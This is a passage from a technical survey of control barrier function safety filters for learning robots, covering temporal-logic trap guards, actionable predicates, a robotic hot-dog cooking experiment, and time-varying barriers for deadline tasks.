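The second problem doesn't appear in the example with C and D because each clause there has only one predicate. It does appear with a rule that the arm must not carry anything over the grill's switch. The trap clause is N ∧ K, where N means "within 10 cm of the switch" and K means "gripper closed". An arm that holds a sausage half a metre from the switch obeys the rule, with a margin of 0.4 m on N. But the filter also turns "not K" into a barrier. If the gripper position runs from 0 for open to 1 for closed, and K means a position above 0.5, this barrier has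 the value −0.5 at position 1. The barrier condition forces a negative value to rise, so the filter opens the gripper and the sausage falls.

The outcome also depends on how the designer writes the guard. The formula for A, B, C and D allows the robot to enter C at the same moment as A if the two overlap, so the exact trap guard is (C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬B) ∨ D. This is equivalent to C ∨ D if C overlaps neither A nor B, but the rule treats the two versions differently. From the clause C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬B it derives three barriers, which require the robot to be outside C, inside A and inside B. The filter would pull the robot towards A and B at once, although they may have no point in common.

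Considering only the nearest clause causes the opposite kind of error. Suppose the robot is in a gap between C and D, 20 cm from C and 30 cm from D, and the policy proposes a 40 cm step towards D. The filter enforces only the barrier for C, and the step moves away from C, so the filter allows it and the robot ends up 10 cm inside D. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition that excludes this. If several barriers must all hold, the smallest barrier value after the step must be at least (1 − γ) times the smallest before it. In the example, the smallest value would fall from 0.2 to −0.1, so the filter would reject the step.

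If all the predicates are distances, the error can occur only when both margins are shorter than one step, so small steps largely remove it. But when predicates have different units, which clause is nearest depends on the choice of units. Suppose the arm is 0.1 m from the grill's forbidden zone, giving the grill clause a robustness of −0.1, while a clause about the gripper has robustness −0.2. The grill clause is nearer, and the filter blocks it. If the designer measures distance in centimetres instead, the grill clause has robustness −10, the gripper clause is nearer, and the filter no longer enforces the barrier around the grill.

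The rule in the earlier preprint avoids this. Li and Belta wrote the negated trap guard as a conjunction of disjunctions, one for each clause, and derived a barrier from each disjunction. For C ∨ D, their filter enforces both barriers at all times. But within each disjunction they chose the option with the smallest margin, although the logic allows choosing the one with the largest. For the arm with the sausage, the options are "away from the switch" (margin 0.4) and "gripper open" (margin −0.5). Their rule selects "gripper open", so the arm also drops the sausage.

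Li and colleagues also offer a stricter rule than their main one, negating every predicate of every clause. They note that the stricter rule prevents violations globally but may sometimes be too restrictive, whereas the main rule gives local safe sets that change as the robot moves.

| Rule | Clauses the filter keeps false | Predicates it negates in each |
|---|---|---|
| What the logic requires | All | At least one |
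| Li and Belta | All | The one whose negation has the smallest margin |
| Li and colleagues, main rule | The nearest | All that the robot can influence |
| Li and colleagues, stricter option | All | All |

None of these rules matches the first row, because choosing freely among predicates requires an "or" between barriers. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) expresses "or" as the maximum of several barrier functions and "and" as the minimum. For the arm with the sausage, the maximum of 0.4 and −0.5 is 0.4, so the gripper may stay closed and the filter only limits how fast the arm approaches the switch.

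The maximum has a kink where its two arguments are equal. In *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn that a controller that uses the maximum directly can be discontinuous. Ahmadi and colleagues note that the kink is not a problem in discrete time, but the permitted actions can then form two separate sets. *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2020) handles the choice between these sets with mixed-integer constraints, which add yes-or-no variables and generally make the problem harder to solve.

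Ong and colleagues avoid the kink in continuous time with one inequality for each barrier. For an "or", let h be the largest of the values h₁, h₂ and so on. Every barrier must then satisfy

ḣₖ ≥ −α(h + |hₖ − h|).

With a constant α, the margin to the switch may fall at a rate of up to 0.4α and the gripper's margin at up to 1.3α. Neither margin has to rise, so the sausage stays in the gripper. The same construction covers requirements that at least r of p conditions hold, such as keeping a minimum number of drones over a site. The construction doesn't ensure that a suitable action exists.

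### What the robot can and cannot change

Li and colleagues call a predicate actionable if the agent has an action that raises its robustness. "Sausage grasped" is actionable, unlike "customer present". The reward ignores non-actionable predicates, so the agent isn't rewarded or penalized for events outside its control. When progress depends only on such events, the reward becomes −‖a‖, where a is the action, and the agent learns to stay still. Baxter stays still until there is both a finished hot dog and a customer.

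The same labels determine which barriers exist. If a trap condition concerns only the robot, such as "the gripper is within 10 cm of the grill", the barrier is the gripper's distance from the grill minus 10 cm. The filter can enforce it without any information about people.

A trap clause can involve both the robot and a person, such as "the gripper is in the serving area while a customer's hand is there". Only the gripper's position is actionable, so the barrier keeps the gripper out of the serving area. If this were the only trap clause, the barrier would do so even when nobody is near. This is safe whatever the customer does, but the robot could never serve.

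When there are other clauses, the nearest-clause rule lets the robot enter the serving area, but the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm inside the serving area and 35 cm from the forbidden zone around the grill, and the customer's hand is 60 cm from the serving area. The serving clause has robustness −0.6, the lower of its two predicates' values, and the grill clause has robustness −0.35, so the filter guards only the grill. The hand approaches at 10 cm per step. When it is 30 cm away, the serving clause becomes the nearest, and its barrier has the value −0.1. With γ = 0.2, the gripper must reduce its intrusion by a fifth at each step. The hand arrives after three steps, when the gripper may still be 5 cm inside.

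The definition gives an empty set of barriers for a condition on the person alone, such as "a customer's hand touches the grill", because no action by the robot changes it. If this clause is the nearest, the set is empty for the whole guard. For example, when the customer's hand is 5 cm from the grill and the gripper is 8 cm from its own forbidden zone, the filter enforces nothing at that step, not even the robot's own distance from the grill. The stricter option would keep the barrier on the robot's distance.

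A designer can sometimes change the specification so that it depends on something the robot controls. For example, the specification could forbid a hand from touching the grill while the grill is on. Since the robot controls the switch, the filter could prevent a violation by keeping the grill off, but the robot could not then cook a hot dog for the customer.

The distance between the robot and a moving person is the most deceptive case. It counts as actionable, because the robot can change it by moving, but the person can change it too. Li and colleagues divide the state into a robot part and an environment part. The filter predicts only the robot part, with the linear model

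s⁺ = W₁s + W₂(a + ā),

where s is the robot's part of the state, a is the policy's action, ā is the correction, and W₁ and W₂ are constant matrices. Everything else keeps its present value in the prediction.

The filter thus treats a walking person as a stationary obstacle, so, as in the earlier example on the line, the robot can meet the constraint at every step and still come too close. Labelling the predicate "actionable" makes this mistake harder to notice. The policy receives the whole state, so it can learn to react to moving objects, but without any guarantee. Later work on ships bounds the speed of other vessels, and a similar bound on the person's speed could fix the constraint here.

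### The knowledge base and the size of the automaton

A specification usually leaves out facts that its author takes for granted. Li and colleagues collect these in a knowledge base, a set of formulas that are supposed to hold throughout every run, and join it to the task specification with a logical "and". One formula is that a gripper cannot be open and closed at the same time, and another is that the gripper stays in a safe region.

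Before training starts, a model checker tests whether the task contradicts the knowledge base, which can save hours of learning an impossible task. The knowledge base also removes useless edges from the automaton. For example, the formula for grasping an object requires the gripper to reach the object while open and then close. Without further knowledge, the automaton has a direct edge from the start to the accepting state that requires the gripper to be open and closed at once. Adding the fact that the gripper can't be both at once removes this edge.

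The first formula, however, needs no enforcement, because no action can make a gripper open and closed at once. The second is true only if something keeps the gripper in the region, which is the filter's task. If the first is also treated as a safety rule, "open and closed" becomes a trap clause with two predicates, and the rule that negates both would forbid the gripper from either opening or closing. The real robots did grasp things, so the software presumably simplified or dropped such clauses.

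Extra knowledge, used carefully, can also repair a guard. If the designer adds to the four-region example the fact that the robot is never in both C and A, or in both C and B, the trap guard at q₀ becomes (C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C) ∨ D, which simplifies to C ∨ D. The barriers that pulled the robot into A and B disappear.

The automaton for the cooking task has 22 states and 43 edges, and the one for the serving task has 8 states and 22 edges. Both are small because the tasks mostly prescribe an order. If a robot must visit ten places in a fixed order, the automaton needs only 11 states, one for each number of visits completed from zero to ten. If the robot can visit them in any order, the automaton needs a state for each possible set of places already visited, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

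The worst case is far larger. It is doubly exponential, as mentioned earlier, even for the newer construction in *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024). The number 2^(2ⁿ) exceeds four billion when n = 5. Some of this growth is unavoidable. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) proves that automata checking a formula on every prefix of a sequence need doubly exponentially many states for some formulas, even if the automata are nondeterministic.

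A large automaton makes the reward more complicated and can slow learning. Li and colleagues suggest replacing it with several small ones, for example one for each subtask such as "grasp" or "apply ketchup". Each automaton would add one discrete variable to the state.

### In the kitchen

The Jaco arm had to turn on the grill, put a sausage on it, return to its home position and wait five minutes. It then had to move the sausage to a bun, apply ketchup, turn off the grill and return home. Baxter had to serve the hot dog, but only once both it and a customer were there. A green plate in the serving area counted as a customer.

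The state had 45 dimensions. Seven described the position and orientation of the gripper, and 35 described those of the grill, the ketchup and three plates. The remaining three were the opening of the gripper, the angle of the grill's switch, and the probability, estimated using a camera, that a finished hot dog was present. A motion-capture system located the objects except for the sausage and the bun, whose positions were inferred from where the robot had put them.

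The state doesn't include the other robot's position, so each robot was an uncontrolled agent to the other, and no barrier could depend on the distance between them. The safe regions that Li and colleagues describe are a fixed box that the gripper must stay inside and the space outside a fixed ellipsoid around the grill.

Training took place entirely in simulation and used PPO, the same algorithm as in the channel experiment. On eight virtual processors, training took 6 hours for cooking and 3 for serving. The plates and the ketchup started each episode in new positions. Li and colleagues also started the automaton in a random state, so that the agent could practise the later stages of the task before mastering the earlier ones.

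With the filter on, the smallest barrier value stayed above zero throughout training for both robots. In a comparison run without the filter, each violation ended the episode and brought a penalty. The violations became smaller as the agent learned, but training alone could not rule them out. As in the channel, the filter had an accurate model and guarded only against stationary objects.

To see what each component contributed, Li and colleagues trained the agent with the automaton's reward alone, with the filter added, with the knowledge base added, and with both added. They then tested each policy in 30 trials of up to 400 steps, with the objects in random positions. A trial counted as a success if its trajectory had positive robustness for the task.

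The filter noticeably raised the success rate on both tasks. The agent no longer had to learn to avoid forbidden regions, and it had longer episodes to learn from, because episodes without the filter stopped at the first violation. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects. The knowledge base also helped, mainly with serving, because its facts remove some of the serving automaton's many branches. The cooking automaton is close to a single chain, so it has few branches to remove. Thirty trials are few for measuring small differences, since the estimate of a true 80% success rate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

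Li and colleagues also tried two methods that learn from demonstrations. They operated each robot by remote control to record 200 demonstrations. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy the demonstrated actions. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. Neither method completed the cooking task. GAIL had slight success at serving, and behaviour cloning had none. GAIL's movements resembled the demonstrations more closely than behaviour cloning's, but they missed the targets by too much to satisfy the predicates. Both methods ran with default settings, so the result is weak evidence of how well tuned versions would do.

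Since the automaton state is part of the policy's input, Li and colleagues could also test each stage of the task separately. Moving to a given position was easiest to learn. Turning the grill on or off took longer because the agent received a reward only once the switch flipped. Applying ketchup took the most steps and had the lowest success rate because it required large changes in the gripper's position and orientation.

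### From a planned path to a moving arm

The policies ran on the real robots without further training. This worked because they produce a path for the gripper and leave the joints to the robot's own controller, so differences between simulated and real joints matter little. For the same reason, the safety guarantee covers only the planned path, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on how closely the robot follows it. If the path passes 1 cm from the grill's forbidden zone and the arm strays 2 cm from the path, the gripper can enter the zone even though every barrier value was positive.

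The filter's linear model contains only the gripper's position and opening. Li and colleagues assume that collisions do not depend on the gripper's orientation, and their barriers don't cover the rest of the arm, so an elbow could hit the grill while the gripper stays clear. They propose extending the method to commands for the individual joints, using a model of the robot's dynamics. Standing still would then no longer always satisfy the constraints, because an arm with momentum, like the braking cart, may be unable to stop in time.

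Another limit that Li and colleagues mention is that the reward measures only the distance to the next automaton state. If the automaton has loops, an agent could collect reward by going round one without ever finishing the task. As a remedy, they suggest potential-based rewards, which depend on the change in a measure of overall progress.

In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) also negate trap guards, but without using a model of the robot. In each automaton state, they require the negation of every guard that leads to a trap, and they keep the "or" inside each negation. A neural network learns to predict the lowest safety margin that will follow an action, and the agent picks the most rewarding action among those with a positive prediction. The method learns from experience which actions to exclude, so it can be wrong while the network is still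 learning. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions and applies only in the limit of unlimited training.

One of their tasks resembles region C, which the robot may enter only after visiting A. The robot must avoid an area until it reaches its first goal, and may then cross it on the way to the second. After 5 million steps of training in simulation, the success rate was 97.5% for a quadcopter, 87.5% for a four-legged robot and 60% for a simple point mass. The two earlier methods in the comparison never exceeded 2.5%. The 60% is an average over five training runs, and its reported spread is possible only if three runs succeeded in every trial and two in none. A policy trained with the same method completed all 16 simulated trials and then moved a real UR5e arm between three goals in a storage cabinet.

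## A robot with deadlines: barrier functions for signal temporal logic

The filters in the channel and the kitchen could enforce the order of events, but not their timing. Baxter could serve a hot dog an hour late without breaking a rule. STL can express deadlines, but it has no convenient automaton, so the filter needs another way to track the task. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, use a barrier that changes with time. The permitted region shrinks as a deadline approaches, until it contains only states that satisfy the formula.

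### A shrinking safe set

Write b(x, t) for the time-varying barrier. At time t, the safe set consists of the states where b(x, t) ≥ 0. Since b now changes even when the robot stands still, the CBF condition has an extra term:

∂b/∂t + ∇b·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(b(x, t)).

The term ∂b/∂t plays the same role as the speed of the person who walked towards the robot on the line. In both cases the boundary moves towards the robot, but here the designer chooses how fast.

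Suppose a robot at x = 6 m must reach the region |x| ≤ 1 within 10 seconds, and its action is its velocity u. In STL this is F with the window [0, 10], applied to h(x) ≥ 0 with h = 1 − |x|. A suitable barrier is

b(x, t) = 7 − 0.6t − |x|.

At t = 0 its value is 7 − 6 = 1, so the robot starts inside the safe set. At t = 10 it equals h = 1 − |x|, so a robot still in the safe set has reached the target. In between, the robot must be within 7 − 0.6t metres of the origin, for example within 4 m after 5 seconds.

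For positive x and α = 1, the condition becomes u ≤ b − 0.6. At the start the limit is 0.4 m/s, so the robot may briefly drive away from the target. On the boundary, where b = 0, it must drive towards the target at at least 0.6 m/s. If the policy always proposes to stand still, the filter allows this for two thirds of a second and then moves the robot, slowly at first and soon at almost 0.6 m/s. At the deadline the robot is inside the target by about a twentieth of a millimetre, so it satisfies the formula with almost no robustness.

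A robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s can always meet the condition, but one with a top speed of 0.5 m/s cannot once b falls below 0.1. If the slower robot's policy proposes to stand still, the program becomes infeasible after about 2.5 seconds, when the robot is 5.4 m from the origin and needs 8.8 seconds to reach the target but has only 7.5 left. It could have arrived exactly on time by leaving at once at full speed. The barrier 6 − 0.5t − |x| would have forced it to do so, because this barrier is zero at the start.

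Lindemann and Dimarogonas call a barrier a candidate if some continuous path stays in the safe set as the set shrinks. The barrier is valid if the robot also has an action that meets the barrier condition in every safe state. In the example, 7 − 0.6t − |x| is a candidate for any robot but valid only for one that can reach 0.6 m/s. Their proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that inputs are unlimited and that the matrix g(x)g(x)ᵀ is positive definite. The second assumption means that the robot can push its state in every direction, which the braking cart cannot do.

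### Templates for the operators

Lindemann and Dimarogonas give a requirement on b for each temporal operator. In every case, b must also be non-negative at the start.

| Formula | Requirement on the barrier |
|---|---|
| "Always" p in a window | b(x, t) ≤ h(x) at every time in the window |
| "Eventually" p in a window | b(x, t′) ≤ h(x) at one time t′ in the window, chosen by the designer |
| p "until" q, with a window for q | An "eventually" barrier for q at t′, and an "always" barrier for p from time zero to t′ |

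The paper's template for "until" enforces p only once the time window opens, but its definition of "until" requires p to hold from time zero. A designer who follows the template literally could let the robot violate p before the window opens.

The "always" template also has to bring the robot to the region in time. In one of the paper's examples, a robot that starts at the origin must stay within 10 units of the point (10, 5) from second 5 to second 15. The barrier is 11e^(−0.4796t) + 9 minus the distance to that point. The permitted distance is therefore 20 at the start, 10 at second 5 and slightly less afterwards. It shrinks at more than 5 units per second at first, whereas a linear decrease from 20 to 10 over those 5 seconds would need only 2 units per second. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic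 Tasks*, switch to linear profiles because a steep start is more likely to exceed what the motors can do.

For requirements joined by "and", Lindemann and Dimarogonas avoid the kinks of the minimum by using a smooth function that is never larger than it:

b = −ln(e^(−b₁) + e^(−b₂) + …).

If this b is non-negative, so is every bᵢ, but the converse is false. When b₁ = b₂ = 0.5, b is 0.5 − ln 2 ≈ −0.19, so the formula excludes a state that meets both requirements by half a metre. The 2021 paper adds a sharpness parameter κ, replacing each bᵢ with κbᵢ and dividing the result by κ. With κ = 10, b is 0.43 at the same state.

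Lindemann and Dimarogonas drop each barrier's term from the sum when its time window closes. Otherwise, in the worked example, the permitted region |x| ≤ 7 − 0.6t would become empty after about 11.7 seconds, although the task ended at 10. Dropping a term can only raise b, so a robot inside the safe set before the switch is still inside after it. The switching times are known in advance because the formula contains them.

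The simulation has five robots that can drive in any direction, with tasks lasting up to 90 seconds. One task requires two of the robots to come within 10 units of each other between seconds 10 and 30. Solving the quadratic program took 5 milliseconds on average on a 1.8 GHz processor, fast enough for 100 updates per second. A single quadratic program computes the actions of all five robots, so both robots in a meeting cooperate. If the target in the worked example were an uncontrolled agent moving away at 0.3 m/s, the robot would need to move at 0.9 m/s rather than 0.6. Filters for moving charging stations or for people with predicted paths therefore need a bound on that motion or a forecast of it.

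### Obstacles, alternatives and nested operators

The original method allows "not" only in front of a predicate, and it excludes "or" and nested temporal operators. It also excludes some formulas that the grammar permits, including ordinary ones such as staying at least 15 units from the point (50, 50) and coming within 10 units of (90, 90) by second 15.

The problem occurs behind the obstacle, on the line through the two points, where the obstacle's barrier and the goal's barrier increase in opposite directions. Where the two barriers have the same value, their gradients cancel in the smooth minimum and the action has no effect on b. Reis and colleagues found resting points of the same kind, where a robot could wait forever, but a robot with a deadline cannot wait because ∂b/∂t keeps lowering b until no action meets the condition. A good policy might steer round the obstacle early and avoid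 such points, but the theorem provides no guarantee for this formula. In the five-robot simulation, Lindemann and Dimarogonas leave collision avoidance out of the formula and add a repulsive force between the robots to the motion model.

An "or" creates a similar point. Suppose a robot at x = 0 must come within 1 m of either 5 or −5 in 10 seconds. The barriers are b₁ = 7 − 0.6t − |x − 5| and b₂ = 7 − 0.6t − |x + 5|, and "or" takes their maximum. By symmetry, any smooth approximation of the maximum that treats b₁ and b₂ alike has zero slope in x at x = 0. This gives the filter no direction to steer the robot, and as time passes the program becomes infeasible, even though driving either way would work.

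Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions*, keep the exact maximum and minimum. At a kink, they solve one small quadratic program for each barrier that determines the value of b. Each program enforces its own barrier's condition and adds a constraint that keeps the robot where that barrier still determines the value. The controller then applies the solution with the lowest objective value. At x = 0, one program drives the robot right and the other drives it left. Both solutions have the same objective value, so the controller can apply either.

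They prove that at least one of the programs always has a solution and that the robot stays in the safe set, again with sufficiently large inputs. The proof also needs concave predicate functions. "Inside a disc" is concave, but "outside a disc" is not, which rules out round obstacles. A designer could describe the outside of a rectangular obstacle as "left of it, or right of it, or above it, or below it", since each of these is concave. However, the proof requires b to stay above a positive constant at each of its local peaks. If the robot must reach a goal on the far side of the rectangle by a deadline, b has a peak in front of the obstacle that falls to zero, so the proof still excludes combining such a goal with the obstacle.

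The same requirement excludes formulas that call for planning ahead. If the robot on the line also had to be at x ≥ 4 from second 12, choosing the left target would be a mistake, but the two programs have the same optimal value when the robot chooses.

In simulation, three robots completed a 60-second task that required at least one pair of them to meet between seconds 10 and 20. Computing the action took 16 milliseconds on average. *Control Barrier Functions for Disjunctions of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Charitidou and Dimarogonas, 2023) instead proposes a continuously differentiable function for disjunctions.

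Nested operators raise a different problem, because the times they refer to may not be known in advance. "Within 10 seconds, reach the target and then stay for 5" lets the robot choose when the five seconds begin, but the template for "always" requires a fixed start time. A designer can fix the start at second 10, which is safe but prevents the robot from finishing early. For "after every visit to A, visit B within 7 seconds", each deadline depends on when the robot last reached A, and there may be many deadlines. Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, design barriers for a broader set of formulas that can include nested operators, and account for the motors' limits.

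### Tubes for the full logic

Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, do not assign a barrier to each part of the formula. They look for a spatiotemporal tube, a ball with a moving centre c(t) and a changing radius r(t), such that every trajectory inside it satisfies the whole formula. The barrier is then simply

b(x, t) = 1 − ‖x − c(t)‖²/r(t)²,

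which is one at the centre of the tube and zero on its surface. Nesting and disjunction cause no difficulty for the barrier, because the formula enters only through its robustness when a computer designs the tube beforehand.

The tube's centre and radius are weighted sums of chosen functions of time, and the method searches for the weights. These must keep the radius above a minimum and the robustness positive throughout the tube, which imposes infinitely many constraints. Das and colleagues instead check a finite grid of points. If neighbouring grid points are at most ε apart and the quantities change at a rate of at most L, the values between grid points can be at most Lε worse than those on the grid. A margin of at least Lε at every grid point is therefore meant to ensure that the constraints hold throughout the tube.

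However, the proof covers only trajectories that keep the same position relative to the centre, which isn't enough to support its conclusion that all trajectories in the tube satisfy the formula. If the tube is wider than a target and sweeps over it, each relative position may pass through the target at a different moment, so a robot that moves around within the tube could miss the target. A designer can fix this for "eventually" by requiring the whole ball to lie inside the target at some moment.

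The proof shows that the ball is never empty, which makes b a candidate barrier in the sense of Lindemann and Dimarogonas. It then treats b as valid without showing that the robot can follow the tube. A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s, for example, cannot keep up with a tube that moves at 2 m/s. Das and colleagues leave input limits and hardware tests to future work.

In simulation, a quadrotor visited three places around a building in turn, each 6 to 7 seconds after the last, until second 42, and then returned to its starting region by second 50. For a benchmark task with nested operators, the computation took 0.5 seconds, against 46 seconds for mixed-integer programming. For simple tasks without nesting, an older method based on funnels was faster, at about 0.15 seconds.

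The tube fixes most decisions before the robot moves. In another simulation, a wheeled robot could visit either of two regions on its way to a goal, but the tube led through only one, so a policy under this filter could not have chosen the other. The calculation would also not account for a person who stepped into the tube.

### How late the robot can leave

A barrier can also leave the policy as much freedom as the deadline allows. Imagine a backup controller that drives to the target at full speed. The robot may do as it likes as long as the backup controller, if it took over now, would still arrive in time. For the robot on the line with top speed v, this gives the barrier

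b(x, t) = 1 + v(10 − t) − |x|.

With v = 0.6, this is the barrier from the worked example, 7 − 0.6t − |x|. With v = 2, it becomes 21 − 2t − |x|, which lets the robot stay at x = 6 until t = 7.5 seconds.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications*, build such barriers for robots whose arrival time has no simple formula. They predict where the backup controller would bring the robot by the deadline, and require this predicted state Φ to lie in the target. Earlier backup barriers looked a fixed time ahead, so a robot always had to be able to reach the target within, say, 2 seconds, but never had to go there. Zhang and colleagues shorten the prediction as the deadline approaches. If h is the margin of the target and F(Φ) the velocity of the state under the backup controller at Φ, the condition is

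∇h·((∂Φ/∂x)ẋ − F(Φ)) ≥ −α(h(Φ)).

The term −F(Φ) accounts for the lost time. For positive x on the line, F(Φ) is −v and the condition reduces to u ≤ αb − v, as before.

Their backup controller is a model predictive controller, which replans a short stretch of motion at every step within the input limits. The method covers "always" and "eventually" but not disjunction or nesting. For "always", it assumes the robot is already in the required region when the time window opens, and the filter does not bring it there.

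In the simulation, an acceleration-controlled robot had to avoid an obstacle and reach one target by second 3 and another by second 6. The filter corrected a reference input that was fixed in advance, and the robot reached the targets at 2.77 and 5.76 seconds. The constraint for the second target took effect only at second 3, so the proof relies on the robot being close enough to that target by then. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more computation than the original time-varying barriers.

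### Adding a learned policy

None of these constructions was tested with a learned policy. The programs of Lindemann and Dimarogonas, Wiltz and Dimarogonas, and Das and colleagues compute the smallest input that meets the barrier condition, as if filtering a policy that always proposes zero. A learned policy's proposal could replace that zero, or the fixed reference input that Zhang and colleagues use.

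In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, Chen, Zou and Li (2023) train a policy but use the barrier to enforce only part of the formula. A layer of robust CBFs, which leave a margin for model errors, keeps the robot in a safe set during training. The reward guides the robot towards the rest of the task. It follows a reference curve derived from the formula's robustness, so the same position can earn different rewards at different times. The policy also depends on time. As in the kitchen example, progress depends on what the policy learns, so the robot can miss a deadline without violating the barrier.

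*BarrierNet* makes the quadratic program the last layer of the neural network. Training can then take the filter into account, because the program's solution is differentiable with respect to its inputs. A forerunner, *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, learned a model of the robot together with the policy and used barriers with that model to improve safety. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, assume a known model and use barriers for the whole formula, including the deadlines. Their formulas may contain "always", "eventually" and "and", but not "until", "or" or nested operators.

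They also handle robots controlled by acceleration, using high-order barriers. If the robot on the line has velocity v and acceleration u, the rate of b = 7 − 0.6t − x is −0.6 − v, which does not contain u. The method therefore defines a second function,

ψ = ḃ + p₁b = −0.6 − v + p₁b,

and applies the barrier condition to it: ψ̇ + p₂ψ ≥ 0. This does contain u. If ψ stays non-negative, so does b. At the start, with v = 0 and b = 1, ψ is non-negative only if p₁ is at least 0.6, so the multiplier has to suit the robot's initial state.

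The method uses three networks. The first runs once at the start and sets the barriers' time profiles and the initial multipliers. The second proposes an action at each step, and the third adjusts the multipliers as the robot moves. The first network's outputs must also satisfy conditions that prevent conflicts. Whenever one requirement ends, its permitted region must still overlap with that of each later requirement. These conditions apply only to pairs of regions, which is weaker than requiring a point common to all of them, since three discs can overlap in pairs without sharing a point.

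Liu and colleagues prove that, at any single moment, the program has a solution as long as ψ is positive, because a large enough last multiplier makes the constraint hold. In the worked example, where α is the only multiplier, the robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s got stuck when b fell to 0.1. Raising α would let it continue, but even if it moved at full speed, b would reach zero one second later, and then no multiplier would help. Training therefore has to keep the robot out of these situations. Liu and colleagues add two requirements to the formula, that ψ stay positive and that the inputs stay within their limits, and train the networks to maximise the robustness of the extended formula. They state that the program is not strictly guaranteed to be feasible. After an initial phase, the input limits are also only part of the training objective.

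In the main experiment, the robot had to reach one region within 2 seconds and another between seconds 2 and 5, while avoiding two obstacles. The best robustness during training was about 0.45 with multipliers that stayed constant during a run, 0.6 with multipliers that changed, and 0.7 with both changing multipliers and the feasibility requirement. Untrained barriers with randomly chosen settings brought the robot to the first region but not to the second.

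Several of the ten test trajectories with constant multipliers passed through an obstacle, although the barriers covered it. The program ran only every 0.1 seconds, and the continuous-time proof does not cover the time between updates. With accelerations of up to 10, the robot's velocity could change by one unit in that time. All ten trajectories with changing multipliers avoided the obstacles, as did ten more with a unicycle robot in a more crowded space. The obstacles and targets were stationary in all of these runs.

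## A robot that must recharge at moving stations while it learns (2026)

In March 2026 Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray published a filter for a robot whose reward is unrelated to the STL formula it must satisfy. The simulated robot earns its reward by reaching a goal region and staying there, but every so often it has to leave to visit a moving charging station. The filter is meant to enforce the whole STL task in every training episode, including the first ones, when the policy has learned almost nothing.

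Earlier work used barrier functions to keep robots charged, but without learning. Ames and colleagues describe six ground robots that monitored an area for longer than their simulated batteries could last. A barrier function kept each robot from running out of energy, and the charging stations were fixed. *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (2019) develops this approach for rechargeable robots in general. The task of Yüksel and colleagues, by contrast, limits the time between charging visits and does not include the battery level, so a robot that uses power faster than the designer expected could satisfy the formula and still run out of power.

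*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yuksel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, also combined temporal logic with a separate reward. Its method switched between policies to satisfy a constraint with a certain probability. That method worked with discrete states, whereas the new filter corrects continuous actions one at a time.

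### Spare time

Suppose the robot must reach a target within r = 30 time units. The target is D = 20 away and has a top speed of v = 0.5. The robot's top speed is 2, but a disturbance such as wind can push it back at up to 0.2, so it can count on only 1.8. In the worst case the target moves straight away from the robot for all 30 time units, which adds 15 to the distance. The barrier is the time left minus the time the robot needs to cover this worst-case distance:

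b = r − (D + vr)/1.8 = 30 − (20 + 15)/1.8 ≈ 10.6.

The value of b is the robot's spare time, which is how long it could hold its position before it had to leave at full speed. If the target moves away during those 10.6 time units, the gap grows to about 25.3. The robot then closes it at 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 per time unit, which takes the remaining 19.4. Until the spare time runs low, the policy has as much freedom as it does under the backup barriers of Zhang and colleagues, which were used with stationary targets.

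In this example, b is non-negative at any distance up to 39. A robot that starts farther away might miss the deadline whatever its policy proposes. Yüksel and colleagues therefore begin each training episode at a random state from the feasible set, the states from which the robot can complete all its visits on time. If the target could move at 1.8 or more, b would be negative at every distance, and no starting point outside the target would be feasible.

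### One barrier for several targets

With several targets, a separate barrier for each is not enough. Buyukkocak and colleagues give the example of a robot on a line that starts at x = 8. It must reach x ≥ 10 by second 5, and x ≤ 5 at some time between seconds 1 and 6. Suppose its top speed is 2 and its policy keeps it still. At second 3 the robot has 1 second to spare for the right-hand target and 1.5 seconds for the left-hand one, so neither barrier has been violated. But visiting both would take at least 3.5 seconds, and only 3 remain before second 6.

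Their solution is to choose a visiting order in advance and calculate the spare time along it. For the i-th target in the order, with remaining time rᵢ, this is

bᵢ = rᵢ − (travel time to the first target) − (travel times from each target to the next, up to the i-th).

The method needs targets of limited size, so the targets here are the intervals from 10 to 11 and from 4 to 5. It measures the distance between two targets from the farthest point of the first, which makes it 6 in either direction. If the robot goes right first, it has 4 seconds to spare for the right-hand target and 2 for the left-hand one. If it goes left first, it has 4.5 seconds to spare for the left-hand target and 0.5 for the right-hand one. Going right first is better because its smallest margin is 2 seconds rather than 0.5. In a simulation of this task, the method met both deadlines, while an earlier method that loosened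 one of two conflicting barriers missed the second deadline.

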